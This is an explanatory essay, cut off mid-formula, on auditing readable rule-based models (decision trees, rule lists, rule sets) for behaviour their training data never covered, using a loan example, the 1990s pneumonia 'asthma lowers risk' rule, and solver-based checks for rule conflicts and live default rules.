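# Learned Rules as a Safety Property: Auditing Readable Models for Behaviour They Were Not Trained to Show

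## What learned rules are and what an auditor looks for

A machine-learning system uses examples, such as past loans marked as repaid or defaulted, to produce a model, a procedure that gives an answer for each new case. Often the model is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers that nobody can read as a statement about loans. A rule-based learner produces a model that a person can read, in the form of if-then rules, a decision tree or a logic program. Researchers have built rule-based learners since about 1970, and industry still uses them. Wei, Nair and colleagues report in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) that engineers in semiconductor plants typically want decision trees as models of steps like etching and polishing, because they can explain a tree to their superiors.

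Readable rules appeal to people who care about safety because they seem to allow a check before anything goes wrong. An auditor could read the rules to find out what the system will do, even with inputs unlike any of its training examples.

### From examples to rules

Suppose a lender has records of 100 past loans, with each borrower's income (in thousands) and debt ratio (the share of income that goes to paying debts). The right answer for each loan was "approve" if the borrower repaid it and "refuse" if not.

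| Income | Debt ratio | Past loans | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| over 50 | up to 0.5 | 40 | approve |
| over 50 | over 0.5 | 20 | approve |
| up to 50 | over 0.5 | 40 | refuse |
| up to 50 | up to 0.5 | 0 | unknown |

A *decision tree* applies a series of tests to the input and gives the answer stored at the endpoint, or leaf, that the input reaches. To grow a tree, the learner tries every available test and keeps the one that best separates the answers. *Decision Trees*, a manual page for the widely used software library scikit-learn, gives the usual measure of separation, Gini impurity. For a group in which a share $p$ of the loans deserve approval, the impurity is $2p(1-p)$, which is zero when all the answers agree. The learner picks the test that gives the lowest average impurity in the two resulting groups, weighted by their size. The 100 loans together have an impurity of 0.48.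 Splitting them at a debt ratio of 0.5 lowers it to about 0.27, and splitting them at an income of 50 lowers it to zero, so the learner chooses the income test and stops. The resulting tree approves everyone with an income over 50 and refuses everyone else.

A *rule list* is a series of rules tried in a fixed order, where the first one that applies gives the answer. Learners commonly build it by covering: they find a rule that fits some of the examples, remove those examples, and look for another rule to fit what remains, as Fürnkranz et al. (2012) explain in *Rule Learning in a Nutshell*. One list that fits the loan records is this:

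```
if income over 50: approve
else if debt ratio over 0.5: refuse
otherwise: approve
```

The top line covers 60 loans and the next line covers the other 40, all without a mistake. The last line is the default rule, which gives the answer when no other rule applies. Learners add one so that every possible input gets an answer.

A *rule set* drops the order, so several rules may apply at once. If the lender used the same rules as a set, an applicant with an income of 80 and a debt ratio of 0.7 would match both "approve" and "refuse". This is called a conflict, and the software needs a way to settle it. Usually the rules vote, but the result can depend on how the votes are counted. Fürnkranz et al. work through a small dataset about which car a person drives, in which one man matches a rule for sports cars and a rule for minis. Adding up the training examples behind each rule gives 4 to 3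 for the sports car. Averaging the two rules' probabilities gives 0.6 to 0.4 for the mini, which is the right answer. The rules are identical in both cases, so a reader who doesn't know the voting method cannot tell which car the system will predict. With more rules, a new input may also match a combination that no training example matched. *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (2024) handles that case by pooling the training examples that matched at least one of the rules, which gives a probability but adds no evidence about the combination itself.

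A *logic program* is a set of logical rules that can describe relations between things. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) illustrates how inductive logic programming learns one. The learner gets background facts (Alice and Bob are lego builders, Claire and Dave are estate agents, Alice and Claire enjoy lego) and examples (Alice is happy, the other three are not). It then searches for rules which, together with the facts, imply the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Here it finds that a person is happy if they are a lego builder and enjoy lego. Such programs usually treat anything they cannot derive as false. This convention acts as a default rule, though it is not written in the program. For example, the program would classify a lego builder who enjoys lego as not happy if the facts did not list them as a lego builder.

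### The applicants nobody had seen

The loan records contain no one with both a low income and low debts. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt ratio of 0.2 matches neither condition in the rule list, so the default rule approves the loan. The decision tree rejects the same applicant, even though both models are correct on all 100 past loans.

The training data do not determine which default answer to use, so something else must. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2018) sets the default to the majority answer among the training examples that no earlier rule captured. The loan case has no such examples, so "approve" and "refuse" tie at zero mistakes. The textbook procedure of Fürnkranz et al. for rule sets uses the majority answer in the whole dataset, which is "approve" by 60 to 40, so low earners with few debts would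 get loans because high earners repaid theirs.

A preference for short models can settle the matter the other way. The method of Angelino and colleagues, called CORELS, searches for the rule list $d$ that minimises

$$R(d) = \ell(d) + \lambda K,$$

where $\ell(d)$ is the share of training examples that the list gets wrong, $K$ is the number of rules before the default, and $\lambda$ is a small penalty per rule, for example 0.01. The loan list makes no mistakes and has two rules, so it scores 0.02. The shorter list "income over 50: approve; otherwise refuse" also makes no mistakes and scores 0.01. CORELS would return the shorter list (or another one-rule list that gives the same answers) with a proof that no list scores better. The proof would be correct, and the refusal of low earners with few debts would still rest on no evidence at all.

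Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) describe this hazard in general terms in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*. They define safety as reducing both the risk of harm, where the probabilities are known, and the uncertainty about harm, where they are not. Ordinary training only deals with risk, since it minimises the average error over the $m$ training examples:

$$R^{emp}(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(h(x_i), y_i).$$

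Here $h$ is the model, $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is its right answer and $L$ is the penalty for a mistake. An input that resembles none of the $x_i$ contributes nothing to the sum. The model's behaviour on such an input depends entirely on the built-in biases of the learning method, such as a bias toward short lists.

An auditor looks for untrained behaviour, meaning behaviour that nobody asked for in training. Its two sources are gaps in the data and patterns that are in the data but wrong for the intended use. Suppose the 20 high earners with heavy debts repaid because the lender had demanded a guarantor from each, and the records have no column for guarantors. The rule "income over 50: approve" then matches the records perfectly, but it will also approve similar people who have no guarantor. A rule in a 1990s medical study that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk came about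 in much the same way. A few loans to low earners with few debts would start to fill the gap in the data, but more records from the same lender would make the guarantor pattern look stronger.

Gaps are harder to spot by reading. "Otherwise: approve" looks the same whether it is based on ten thousand past loans or none. Fürnkranz et al. print the number of training examples each rule covers beside it, and remark that one can ignore these numbers when applying the rules. They matter a great deal for an audit, however, because a rule that was right on its only example and a rule that was right on all 99 of its examples both have a perfect record, but one mistake would lower the first to 50% and the second only to 99%.

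Example counts can also mislead an auditor. The tree's leaf for incomes up to 50 has 40 training examples, all defaults, so software that estimates probability from the examples in a leaf would give "refuse" a 100% chance of being right, even for the applicant with hardly any debts. To find the gap, an auditor has to check where the examples lie within the region the leaf covers. Varshney and Alemzadeh warn of a related problem in systems that pass a case to a human when it lies close to the boundary between two answers, where the model's answer is assumed to be least certain. Distance from the boundary means very little in a region without training examples, so they recommend always sending rare combinations of features to a human.

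### Rules that decide and rules that describe

In the loan example, the rules are the deployed system, and the computer runs those three lines for each applicant. In other cases, the deployed system is something unreadable, such as a neural network, and someone fits a readable model, called a surrogate, to imitate it. People read the surrogate, but the original system still makes the decisions.

The usual measure of a surrogate is its fidelity, the share of tested inputs on which it gives the same answer as the model it imitates. For a surrogate $g$, a model $f$ and a collection $S$ of $n$ tested inputs,

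$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{number of } x \text{ in } S \text{ with } g(x) = f(x)}{n}.$$

Fidelity measures how closely two models agree. It doesn't measure whether either is right, and it depends on $S$. Suppose the lender deploys a neural network that approves low earners with few debts, and an auditor fits the one-question tree to it using the 100 past loans. Fidelity is 100% because those loans include no low earners with few debts. The auditor reads the tree and wrongly concludes that the system never lends to anyone with an income of 50 or less.

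Rudin (2018) argues more broadly against surrogates in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. A surrogate that matched the original model perfectly would make the original unnecessary, so any surrogate worth having alongside the original must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the original 90% of the time gives a wrong account the other 10% of the time, and the user usually cannot tell which cases those are. Even a surrogate that gives all the same answers may reach them in a different way. Rudin's example is a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data Rudin had worked with, so a surrogate could imitate the model fairly well with a rule about race. An auditor who read that rule as a description of how the model works would wrongly conclude that the model uses race.

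### The argument that readable models are safer by design

Varshney and Alemzadeh ask what several strategies from safety engineering would mean for machine learning. One is inherently safe design, which removes a hazard instead of controlling it, such as building an airship without hydrogen. They count readable models as inherently safe design because people can find and remove parts that merely reflect quirks of the data. Interpreting an unreadable model afterwards does not count, in their view, because the interpretation is not the rule that makes the predictions. Rudin makes the same distinction and concludes that people making high-stakes decisions should use readable models in the first place.

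Rudin thinks readable models usually lose little or no accuracy when the data consist of meaningful columns such as age or income, and cites a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. In that project, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while reading the models exposed errors in the data and led to larger improvements. This is only one project, reported by a participant, and the result does not carry over to images or free text, where neural networks clearly performed better when Rudin wrote.

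The argument is sound as far as surrogates go. If the rules are the system, the auditor reads exactly what the computer runs. But the airship comparison implies more than that. An airship without hydrogen is safe from a hydrogen fire whether or not anyone inspects it, while making a model readable doesn't make it any safer until a person reads it, recognises the bad rule and removes it. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) later put the claim more modestly, writing that readable models "permit a decision of trust, rather than trust itself", and that decision may well be to distrust.

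*Trust in AI* (2022) goes further and argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. It cites image analysis in biology, where recommended practice relies on robustness tests and on performance on data kept back from training. The loan example clearly supports the claim that interpretability is not sufficient. It does not support the claim that interpretability is unnecessary, because data kept back from the same 100 records would also have contained no low earners with few debts, and both models would have passed.

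### What "readable" means

Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that papers called their models interpretable without saying in what sense. He distinguished three properties that a model can have independently of one another.

A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and work through the whole model by hand in reasonable time. The three-line loan list easily meets this test. Any type of model can be too large to simulate, and Lipton denies that rule systems and decision trees are inherently interpretable, because a long enough rule list or a deep enough tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. In a tree, the path for one applicant can be short even when the whole tree is enormous. A clerk could check a single decision in such a tree, but nobody could check all of them, as an audit for untrained behaviour requires.

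Decomposability means that each part makes sense by itself. "Income over 50" meets this standard only if the reader knows whose income it is and over what period. In a rule list, a line's meaning also depends on its position. Read alone, "debt ratio over 0.5: refuse" seems to reject everyone with heavy debts, but the list approves an applicant with an income of 80 and a debt ratio of 0.9 because the line above it applies first. Each line applies only if no earlier line did, so a reader who reaches the fortieth line has 39 earlier conditions to keep in mind. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) excludes rule lists because they are difficult to explain.

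Algorithmic transparency is the degree to which people understand how a training method arrives at a model and can prove things about the result. CORELS does well here because it proves that no rule list has a better score than the one it returns. Ordinary tree learners do less well, since they choose the best question at each step without looking ahead, and the scikit-learn manual warns that small changes in the data can produce a completely different tree. An auditor who has checked one tree therefore knows little about the tree that next month's retraining will produce.

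A model can have all three properties and still lend to people on no evidence, as the loan list does. The field has not settled on a definition of interpretability since Lipton wrote. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls the term ill-defined and sorts its models by Lipton's three senses. It limits the depth of its decision trees so that a person can follow them. *SR4-Fit* (2026), which presents a new rule learner, scores the understandability of rules by their stability, compactness and complexity, and deliberately leaves out how well they predict. This is a sensible way to measure readability, but a high score is not evidence of how a model will behave.

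### Reading, testing and verification

Reading a set of rules is one of three ways to get assurance about them. It lets the reader apply knowledge that the data lack. A loan officer who sees "income over 50: approve" may remember the guarantors. Someone who has never worked at the lender will probably find the rule reasonable, so the result depends heavily on who reads the rules.

An auditor tests a model by running it on examples with known answers and counting the mistakes. The examples must be new to the model. Fürnkranz et al. describe a learner that writes one rule for each positive training example, repeating all its details, and labels everything else negative. It scores 100% on the training data but misses every new positive case. In their car dataset, four attributes allow 24 combinations, with 18 in the training data and the other six in the test data. The learned rules classify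 17 of the 18 and five of the six correctly. The one test mistake is a single man with primary schooling and children, who drives a family car; no learned rule covers him, so the default rule assigns him a mini. The test found this fault because it happened to include every combination missing from training. With 30 yes-or-no attributes, there would be more than a billion combinations, far too many for any test to cover.

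Verification is a proof, usually by computer, that a stated property holds for every input in a stated range. For the loan list, a person can prove by hand that nobody loses an approval by earning more, with the debt ratio unchanged. Anyone with an income over 50 stays over 50 after a rise, so the top line still approves them. Anyone approved at or below 50 has a debt ratio of at most 0.5, so after a rise either the top line or the default rule approves them. The property therefore holds for every possible applicant, including those missing from the records. The property "nobody with an income up to 50 gets a loan" fails, and the applicant with an income of 30 and a debt ratio of 0.2 is a counterexample, an input on which it fails. For longer lists, a solver is a program that can search for counterexamples or prove that none exist. Readability helps here in a more mechanical way than Rudin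 or Varshney and Alemzadeh had in mind. Wei and colleagues show that the simple structure of a decision tree lets a computer find exactly where it differs most from another tree, over every input in a chosen range.

A proof covers only a property that someone thought to state and that the model's inputs can express. The lender can prove things about income and debt ratio, but it cannot check the property "approve heavy debtors only if they have a guarantor" because the model has no input for guarantors. A test on the old records would not reveal the problem either, since every heavy debtor who repaid had a guarantor. The lender would need someone who knows how it used to work to read the rules, or a test on new loans made without guarantors, which it would pay for in defaults.

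## The rule that said asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia

The asthma rule came from a project at the University of Pittsburgh in the 1990s. The researchers wanted to lower hospital costs by finding pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home.

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) reports the main experiment, which used the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of them died in hospital. Clinical experts picked 46 variables from the start of each stay, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models included a neural network, a rule learner and logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum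 of the variables into a probability. The model should identify a large group of patients with almost no deaths, so the researchers counted the deaths among the patients each model predicted would survive.

The rule learner used two programs. The first, RL, started from general rules and made them more specific. It kept each rule that was strong enough on the training patients and covered at least one patient the earlier rules missed. Four runs with different thresholds produced a pool of 738 rules. One published rule predicts survival for anyone under 23 with a blood oxygen level above 47.5, and another predicts death if systolic blood pressure is below 60. The second program, OP, put the rules in order, giving extra weight to patients misclassified by the rules already placed. It then cut the list off at the point that gave the lowest total penalty for mistakes.

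Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, tried a range of costs on the same patients. When both kinds of mistake were weighted equally, the rules called 98.9% of the test patients low-risk and were right about 90% of the time, which is no use because about 90% survive anyway. When wrongly calling a patient low-risk was weighted 30 times as heavily as the opposite mistake, the rules called 1,521 patients low-risk, and 15 of them died. Overall accuracy fell to 45%, but this was the kind of model the doctors had asked for, with a death rate of about 1% in the low-risk group.

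If rules conflicted, OP added up the strengths on each side and predicted the outcome with the larger total. If no rule applied, it predicted death. This default is much safer than "otherwise: approve" in the loan list, because nobody goes home unless at least one rule predicts survival. An auditor worried about patients wrongly sent home could therefore start with the rules that predict survival. Ambrosino and colleagues had hoped for a model that a physician could work out on paper, but the rule sets in the 1997 paper have between 90 and 427 rules each, so the auditor would still have many to read.

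### Where the rule is on record

Neither of these papers mentions the asthma rule, and both include asthma only as one of the inputs. The story comes from later accounts by Rich Caruana, a co-author of the 1997 paper who worked on the project's neural networks. The fullest version in a research paper is in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), which gives the rule as HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x), meaning that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general.

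That is a recollection from about twenty years later, and it doesn't include the rule's strength or the number of patients it covered. The evidence for the pattern itself is much better, because Caruana and colleagues trained a new model on the same 14,199 patients, and asthma lowers the predicted risk in that model too.

### Why low risk in hospital doesn't mean low risk at home

Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that when he asked the project's doctors about the rule, they thought it was probably a true pattern. Doctors regard asthma as a serious risk in pneumonia, so they probably admitted these patients at once, perhaps straight to intensive care. Asthmatics also watch their breathing and probably came in sooner. The 2015 paper presents the intensive care as fact. In a 2024 interview with the North Carolina Medical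 Journal, Caruana again attributed the low risk to the very good treatment these patients usually get.

None of the 46 variables records what treatment a patient got, just as the loan records have no column for guarantors. A model trained on them can estimate

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, the care asthmatics usually got}),$$

but the decision about whom to admit depends on

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, sent home}).$$

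If asthmatics with pneumonia have a low death rate because of the care they receive, then a model that sends them home because of that rate takes away the care that keeps it low.

Cooper and colleagues had already described this problem in general terms. Their data covered only hospital patients, so they had to assume that anyone with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They thought it would be unethical to assign patients to home or hospital at random. Instead, they suggested giving the model's advice to a random subset of doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients. Reading the rules identified a specific group, patients with asthma, for whom the assumption fails if the doctors' explanation of the asthma rule is right.

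Caruana points out that an insurer who wants to know how many patients will die should keep the rule, because asthmatics who get the usual care really do die less often.

A reader also can't tell from the rule alone how many asthmatics would have gone home, because the model combined it with many others, and a rule about low blood pressure could outweigh it.

### The case against the neural network

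The researchers planned a clinical trial, and the neural networks were the obvious candidates because they were the most accurate models. Caruana and colleagues explain why the project decided against them. The networks had learned from the same patients as the rule learner, so they had surely found the asthma pattern too. The team could have fixed that by retraining the networks without asthmatics, removing the asthma variable, or relabelling the asthmatics as deaths. But nobody could tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also got aggressive treatment, for example, a network might recommend sending them home. The project chose logistic regression for the trial. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

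The first step of this argument, that the network also learned the pattern, is likely to be right. The team wrote "certainly" in the 2015 paper, while Caruana wrote "probably" in his 2017 slides, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*. Rule learning, logistic regression and the later model all picked up the pattern, so it would be surprising if a flexible network with asthma among its inputs had not. The team could have checked without understanding the network, by changing "asthma" to "no" for the asthmatics in the test set and seeing whether the predicted risk went up. Neither the 2015 paper nor the 2017 slides mention such a check.

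The second step, about unknown patterns, matters more to the argument. The asthma rule mainly made this step vivid, and the step would have applied just as well if the rule learner had found nothing odd.

### How much accuracy was at stake

A less accurate model also puts patients at risk, so the size of the networks' advantage matters. Caruana and colleagues compare models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. They report that the networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77 on one dataset, and that the networks led by about 0.02 on the 14,199 patients.

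The larger gap appears to come from Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*. They used a different set of 2,287 patients, some of whom had stayed at home, and predicted "dire outcomes", which included severe complications and some admissions to intensive care as well as death. Their AUC figures depend a lot on the number of training patients:

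| Model | 400 patients | 800 | 1,200 | 1,601 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best neural network | 0.836 | 0.862 | 0.866 | 0.863 |
| Rule learner | 0.814 | 0.839 | 0.823 | 0.851 |
| Logistic regression | 0.818 | 0.829 | 0.828 | 0.774 |

Logistic regression got much worse when it had the most data, and the researchers suspect the way they selected its variables. The rule learner scored 0.851 with only 35 rules, which was not significantly different from the network. So the gap of 0.09 mostly reflects one badly fitted logistic regression, and is a poor guide to what readability costs. (Asthma is not among the 22 variables in those 35 rules, so the asthma rule probably came from the larger dataset.)

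On the larger dataset, the 1997 paper found that the error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other. The researchers estimated that distinguishing logistic regression from the other models would take about 450,000 patients on average. Because the error rates were so low, a difference of less than one percentage point could still matter. Across repeated random splits of the data, when each model selected the 30% of patients with the lowest predicted risk, 0.9% of the network's selections died, compared with 1.5% for a nearest-neighbour method, which predicts from the most similar past patients. The difference is six deaths per thousand patients selected. But both of these models are unreadable, and the 1997 data don't show a reliable advantage for the network over logistic regression.

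The 2005 paper, which Caruana co-authored, estimates that using the network to decide admissions could save the US about $1.5 billion a year, and it does not warn about the asthma pattern. Following the network's predictions would have meant treating 394 of the test patients at home, 132 of whom had actually been in hospital. The estimate assumes that these 132 would have done just as well at home, but the asthma rule gives reason to doubt that.

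### What an additive model showed in the same records

The new model that Caruana and colleagues trained in 2015 is a generalized additive model. It isn't made of rules, but a person can read it, because each variable makes its own separate contribution to the prediction:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability of death, $\beta_0$ is a baseline, and each $f_j$ is a curve that the learner fits to one variable and that a reader can view as a graph. The last sum adds a few terms for pairs of variables. The left-hand side is the log-odds of death. A patient with a 10% risk of death has log-odds of about −2.2. Being 86 adds 0.35, which raises the risk to about 14%. Being under 50 instead subtracts about 0.25, which lowers the risk to about 8%.

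The model has 56 terms, 46 for single variables and 10 for pairs, so an expert could go through all of them in an afternoon. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, an unreadable method that averages many decision trees. On these data, making the model readable doesn't seem to have made its predictions worse.

The additive model had learned the asthma pattern and others like it. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana adds heart disease in a 2017 talk. As with asthma, the likely reason is that these patients are already under a doctor's care and get treated quickly. Caruana says that the 1990s rule learner had no rules about chest pain or heart disease, and that the team only noticed those patterns once they had the additive model.

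The first audit caught one dangerous pattern but missed at least two others of the same kind in the same data. This may be partly because RL kept a new rule only if it covered someone whom earlier rules missed, so a pattern among patients who were already covered might never become a rule. A bad rule is a good reason to suspect a network trained on the same data, but the lack of a rule about chest pain was no reason to think the network was safe for people with chest pain.

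The additive model also exposed a problem with how the database stored its values. In the graph for heart rate, 91% of patients have a recorded rate of zero and none has a rate between 40 and 120, because normal and missing values were both coded as zero. A note under a table in the 1997 paper explains this, but the 2015 paper still describes the heart rates as a surprise. A hospital that entered a healthy heart rate of 80 would be giving the model a value that appears nowhere in the training data. The graph's line continues through 80, but no data support it there, and Caruana and colleagues admit that they don't know what risk the model should predict.

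This coding can also mislead someone who reads the rules. A doctor would assume that "under 23 with blood oxygen above 47.5" covers young people with normal oxygen. If RL worked from the same stored values, the rule excluded them, because their oxygen was stored as zero.

Even the additive model's readers didn't catch everything at first. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* prints a graph for creatinine, a measure of kidney function, but doesn't discuss it. *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024) describes asking GPT-4 to look for surprises in the creatinine graph from a model of the pneumonia data. GPT-4 pointed out that the predicted risk falls when creatinine rises above about 5, and again above about 10.4, although high creatinine is normally a bad sign. It also noted the wide error bars. Patients with creatinine this high may be on dialysis and see doctors often, so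 the extra care could explain their lower risk, as with asthma. The dips may also just be noise.

Additive models can also help answer the original question of what a network has learned. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, trained new networks on the pneumonia data and fitted additive surrogates to them. To check the method, they trained a network on blood oxygen and breathing rates that doctors had grouped into ranges. They gave the surrogate only the ungrouped numbers, but its curves still had steps at the boundaries between ranges. However, the typical gap between surrogate and network was 0.35 in log-odds, more than half the 2015 model's difference between the youngest and oldest patients.

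*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) tests a more direct approach. The researchers planted flaws in clinical models and had a language model look for problems, using a prompt that did not mention the flaws. In most runs, the language model could only query the clinical model with made-up patients. Among the problems it could report was an input whose effect contradicts medical knowledge, which is how the asthma pattern would appear to an auditor limited to queries.

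### Repairing the model

Caruana and colleagues suggest that an expert can repair the additive model by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Neither repair determines the right value. Zero means that asthma makes no difference, which the doctors did not believe, and a positive value has to come from a source other than these records.

Deleting the asthma variable and retraining is worse. The 2015 paper lists this as a possible repair for the networks, but by 2017 Caruana was warning against it, because a model can pick up the same pattern from related variables. In the pneumonia data, one of the 46 variables is the number of diseases a patient has from a list of ten that includes asthma. The other nine diseases have their own variables, so a network could recover the asthma variable by subtracting those nine from the total.

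*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) considers instead adding a variable for the treatment that made asthmatics safer. A model retrained with that variable would probably learn that asthma by itself raises the risk. This would work only if some asthmatics had gone without the treatment, because otherwise the model couldn't separate the effect of asthma from the effect of the treatment.

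### Later evidence on asthma and survival

Later medical studies support the pattern more than they support the intensive-care explanation. *Asthma is associated with a lower risk of sepsis and sepsis-related mortality*, by Joe Zein of the Cleveland Clinic and colleagues, covers US hospital patients with pneumonia, urinary tract infections or skin infections. The researchers adjusted for age, sex, race, income, hospital location and other illnesses, and according to Consult QD's *Asthma associated with decreased sepsis related mortality* they excluded current and former smokers. Asthmatics' odds of dying in hospital were 0.41 times those of other patients, as reported in Medical Xpress' *Protective association identified for asthma against sepsis* (2017). If the benefit extends to urinary and skin infections, aggressive treatment of breathing problems is very unlikely to explain all of it.

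Studies of COVID-19 patients have found similar results. Mass General's *Asthma Not Associated with Poorer Outcomes in Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients* compares 80 inpatients who had asthma with 323 similar patients who did not. The asthmatics were 48% less likely to need intensive care and no more likely to die. Healio's *Asthma associated with lower mortality among patients hospitalized for COVID-19* (2023) describes a larger group of patients in Connecticut, in which asthmatics had lower organ failure scores and lower mortality than patients with no airway disease.

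COVID-19 is a different disease, and these patients fell ill more than thirty years after those in the Pittsburgh data. But the results fit the other half of the doctors' explanation, that asthmatics reach hospital earlier. Doctors may also admit them with milder infections. In that case, some of the asthmatics in the 1980s records were less ill than their measurements suggested, and sending similar patients home would be less dangerous than Caruana and colleagues believe. They write that asthmatics have "much higher risk (if not hospitalized)" but give no figure, and none of these later studies followed asthmatics who stayed at home with pneumonia. Either way, the project was right to distrust the rule, because nobody could tell from records of hospital patients which explanation was true.

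## Conflicts and gaps in rule sets made by common software

A doctor could tell that the asthma rule looked wrong by reading one line, but other faults come from how rules combine and can't be seen in any single line. Two sensible rules may give opposite answers for the same person, or a set of sensible rules may leave some people to the default rule. Siala and colleagues wrote programs that look for such faults across every input a model could receive, and ran them on models from four toolkits.

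### Three checks and the facts they need

The first check looks for conflicts. The program takes two rules with different answers and asks a solver for an input that meets the conditions of both. If $L_i$ stands for the conditions of rule $i$, and $B$ for background facts about which inputs are possible, then rules $i$ and $j$ conflict exactly when some input satisfies

$$B \wedge L_i \wedge L_j,$$

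where $\wedge$ means "and". The program repeats this for every pair of rules with different answers. In the loan rules, used as a set, it finds the conflict between "income over 50: approve" and "debt ratio over 0.5: refuse", with an input such as an income of 80 and a debt ratio of 0.7.

The second check finds out whether the default rule is live, meaning that some input meets the conditions of no other rule. This takes a single question about all $r$ rules together. With $\neg$ for "not", the default rule is live exactly when some input satisfies

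$$B \wedge \neg L_1 \wedge \neg L_2 \wedge \dots \wedge \neg L_r.$$

In the loan rules, the solver can reach the default rule only with an income of at most 50 and a debt ratio of at most 0.5. The applicants missing from the lender's records fit that description, so the default rule can apply to real applicants.

Neither check uses the training data, so the solver would have given the same result if the records had contained a thousand low earners with few debts. The conflict, however, covers 20 past loans that borrowers repaid, so the lender has some evidence about which answer is right, but an auditor has to look up such examples separately.

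The third check looks for redundant conditions, whose removal wouldn't change what the rules cover. Siala and colleagues call a condition locally redundant if it follows from the rest of its own rule. In their example, a rule requires a salary and an age over 10, but only adults have salaries, so the age condition has no effect. A condition is globally redundant if deleting it would make its rule cover new inputs, but other rules with the same answer already cover all of them. Redundant conditions don't affect the predictions, but they can mislead a reader, who may think that the model treats people differently at the age of 10.

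The solver needs background facts because it treats each condition as independently true or false. Without them, it may propose an input whose length is both equal to 17 and over 30. A program can generate facts of this kind from the numbers in the rules, but a person has to supply others, such as Siala and colleagues' example that an unemployed person cannot have a salary over 50,000. If a lender's rules refuse the unemployed and approve anyone with a salary over 50,000, a solver without that fact reports a conflict over an applicant who cannot exist.

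Missing facts therefore produce false alarms about conflicts and default rules, and can also hide redundancies. A false fact is more dangerous because it can hide a real conflict. If an applicant lost their job last month but the form still shows last year's salary, both rules apply to them, even though the check has ruled that case out as impossible. The experiments used only facts that a program could generate, so some of the conflicts found may involve impossible inputs.

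### What the toolkits produced

For three of the toolkits, Siala and colleagues took datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection. Each dataset had to have at least 100 examples and, for classification tasks, at least 20 of each class. The library scikit-learn and the product Interpretable AI learned decision trees, and each path from the top of a tree to a leaf counted as a rule. Interpretable AI searches for the best possible tree, while scikit-learn picks one question at a time. Orange, a data-mining program, learned unordered rule sets. The fourth toolkit, Boomer, learned up to 100 rules per model on its own standard datasets. The solver had an hour for each model.

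| Software and type of model | Models | Ran out of time | Average number of rules | Opposing pairs in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn, trees that choose an answer | 196 | 21 | 35 | none |
| scikit-learn, trees that predict a number | 28 | 8 | 70 | none |
| Interpretable AI, trees that choose an answer | 177 | 0 | 17 | none |
| Interpretable AI, trees that predict a number | 28 | 0 | 56 | none |
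| Orange, rule sets | 127 | 12 | 175 | 50% |
| Boomer, voting rules | 180 | 16 | 97 | 99% |

Every input to a tree follows exactly one path, so trees have no conflicts and need no default rule. A path can still cover people nobody has data on, as the loan tree shows.

The Orange figure means that about half of all pairs of rules with different answers can apply to the same input. The average Orange model has 175 rules and two possible answers. If the rules split evenly between the answers, there are about 7,700 opposing pairs, and roughly 3,800 of them conflict, which is too many for anyone to keep track of while reading.

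The figure is less surprising given that the rules are short, as Siala and colleagues limited Orange to three or five conditions per rule. When the only background facts concern ranges of values, two rules avoid a conflict only if they require incompatible values in the same column, such as an income over 50 and an income up to 40. A rule about income and a rule about debts always conflict, because someone could meet both.

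The 50% is also a share of pairs, which makes it a poor guide to how many people are affected. One conflict might involve a single odd combination of values, while another involves a third of all applicants. The study doesn't measure how many people the conflicts affect or how often Orange settles them wrongly. It also doesn't report how many default rules were live, though a check for this exists.

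Some learners try to limit conflicts, but Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) point out in *No silver bullet* that one well-known method counts conflicts only on the rows of the dataset. Its rules may still conflict on other inputs, which matter most to an auditor of untrained behaviour. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev know of no learner that guarantees a rule set with no conflicts and an answer for every input.

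### Boomer's conflicts are deliberate

The 99% for Boomer looks much worse than Orange's 50%, but Boomer's rules are supposed to overlap. Rapp, Loza Mencía and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Gradient Boosted Multi-label Classification Rules*, explain the design. Each rule gives a score instead of an answer, and the model adds up the scores of all the rules that apply. For a yes-or-no question, the total is

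$$F(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} b_t(x)\, p_t,$$

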